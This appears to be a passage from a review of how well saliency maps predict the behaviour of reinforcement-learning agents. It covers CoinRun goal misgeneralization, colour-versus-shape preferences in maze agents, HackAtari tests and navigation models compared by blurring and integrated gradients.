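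The network that Hilton and colleagues published also ignores a coin that is not in its usual place, at least in a slightly different version of the game. Yet their maps usually gave the coin a positive score. Someone could easily have taken such a map as evidence that the agent was trying to reach the coin.

Counting coins could be just as misleading, because an agent on its way to the end of the level often runs into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. It suggests that the standard agent's small lead may come from its skill at avoiding hazards. Langosco and colleagues, who used an invisible coin as their baseline, found that their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often, so it may not have been completely indifferent to the coin.

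Over 950 images, the critic's estimate of the state value was much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. A gradient map of the value highlighted the wall at the end of the level at least as much as the coin.

The critic assigned high value to reaching the wall, but the actor's policy did not target it. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the critic's value was highest just before the agent reached it. If the policy had targeted the wall, the agent would have stopped there or come back, but it ran straight through in all 114 cases. A map of the state value can therefore describe the critic accurately and still lead to a wrong prediction about the agent's moves.

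More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to head for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent trained with coins at varying positions in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere.

### Colour or shape?

A map can correctly highlight the object an agent is heading for without showing which property of the object attracts the agent. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

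In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to find out why. Within each experiment they changed only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others preferred the gem.

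They traced this to the way computers store colour. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, and yellow is a mixture of red and green:

| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

An agent can find the yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both, and all three work equally well in training. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green grid can't see a red line, so it goes to the gem. It can see both a green line and the gem, so its choice between them may depend on shape. Given a choice between a red and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. Their choices in that test explained 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so something besides the colour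 grids must also matter.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek made no saliency maps, but integrated gradients with a black baseline would probably give the yellow line credit for every agent that uses it. Adding up the scores for the three colour channels would hide which channel the agent relies on. Separate maps for red, green and blue could reveal that, but they still wouldn't show whether the agent would follow a yellow gem, because a map of a maze with only a line in it can't be used to compare the two shapes.

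A highlight also doesn't show whether the agent seeks an object or avoids it. Signed scores help if the target is a comparison between two moves, such as "right" minus "left". An object on the right should then usually score positive if the agent approaches it and negative if the agent avoids it. But correlated objects can distort the signs. In an example from Hilton and colleagues, the network's value estimate should rise by 2% when the end of a level comes into view, along with a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The wall's negative score in the second case doesn't mean that the agent avoids walls. A more direct test is to move the object to the agent's other side and check whether the agent turns round.

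### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still interpret maps without changing the scene. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compared five kinds of agent on ten CoinRun levels and used Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation maps to describe one kind as focusing on platform edges and collectibles. Given the coin experiments, a highlighted coin in CoinRun is poor evidence that an agent has learned to seek the coin.

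Blüml and colleagues tested agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games, most of them meant to be easier than the originals. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars stand still. Every type of agent did significantly worse overall on the altered games, whereas people adapted far better. The researchers take this as evidence that the agents had learned shortcuts, though some agents may have done worse only because the frames were unfamiliar.

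They also argue that altering the game is the only way to expose such shortcuts explicitly. *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced the software for these alterations, likewise calls maps insufficient for detecting the misdirected agents in Pong and CoinRun. This goes too far as a general rule, since maps did expose the agents that used hint pixels. But those maps could be confirmed only because the experimenters had planted the hints, which was also an intervention.

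Beylier and colleagues found more evidence that maps predict behaviour. The maps for their Pong agents assigned some saliency to a second ball even when it was worth no points. When they tested 20 agents per version, with 100 trials each, agents trained with the worthless ball still went for it some of the time, as the maps would suggest.

They also studied a simulated arm that had to press one of four buttons, depending on the colour of a screen. The agents' attribution went more to readings from the arm's joints and muscles than to the camera image, which suggested that the agents had memorised where the buttons were. In new agents trained with moving buttons, the buttons received a significantly larger share of the attribution (p = 0.009), which is consistent with that explanation. But the new agents also performed far worse, averaging −4.5 against 76.4, so the two groups differed in skill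 as well as in what they relied on. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have tested more directly whether they had memorised the positions.

Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, bring integrated gradients into the comparison. They studied four policies that follow written directions through a building, all based on large models that process both text and images. Their intervention method blurs parts of the image and measures how far the planned route changes. For 200 decisions, they marked the regions that a person would consider important and checked how much of each map's most highlighted area fell inside them:

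| Policy | Blurring, top 1% | Integrated gradients, top 1% | Blurring, top 50% | Integrated gradients, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

For three of the policies, the peaks of the blurring maps matched people's choices better than those of the integrated gradients maps, but the two methods were almost equal over larger areas. Makowski and colleagues suggest that gradients may weaken as they pass back through such large networks, which would make the integrated gradients maps more diffuse. The methods also differ in that integrated gradients explained the average log-probability of the model's written output, while the blurring method measured changes in the route.

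Agreement with people is also the wrong standard for predicting behaviour, because a policy may rely on something that no person would mark. A better comparison would hide the regions that each method ranks highest and measure how often the policy chooses a different move. The test should not hide them by blurring, because that would favour the method that itself uses blurring.
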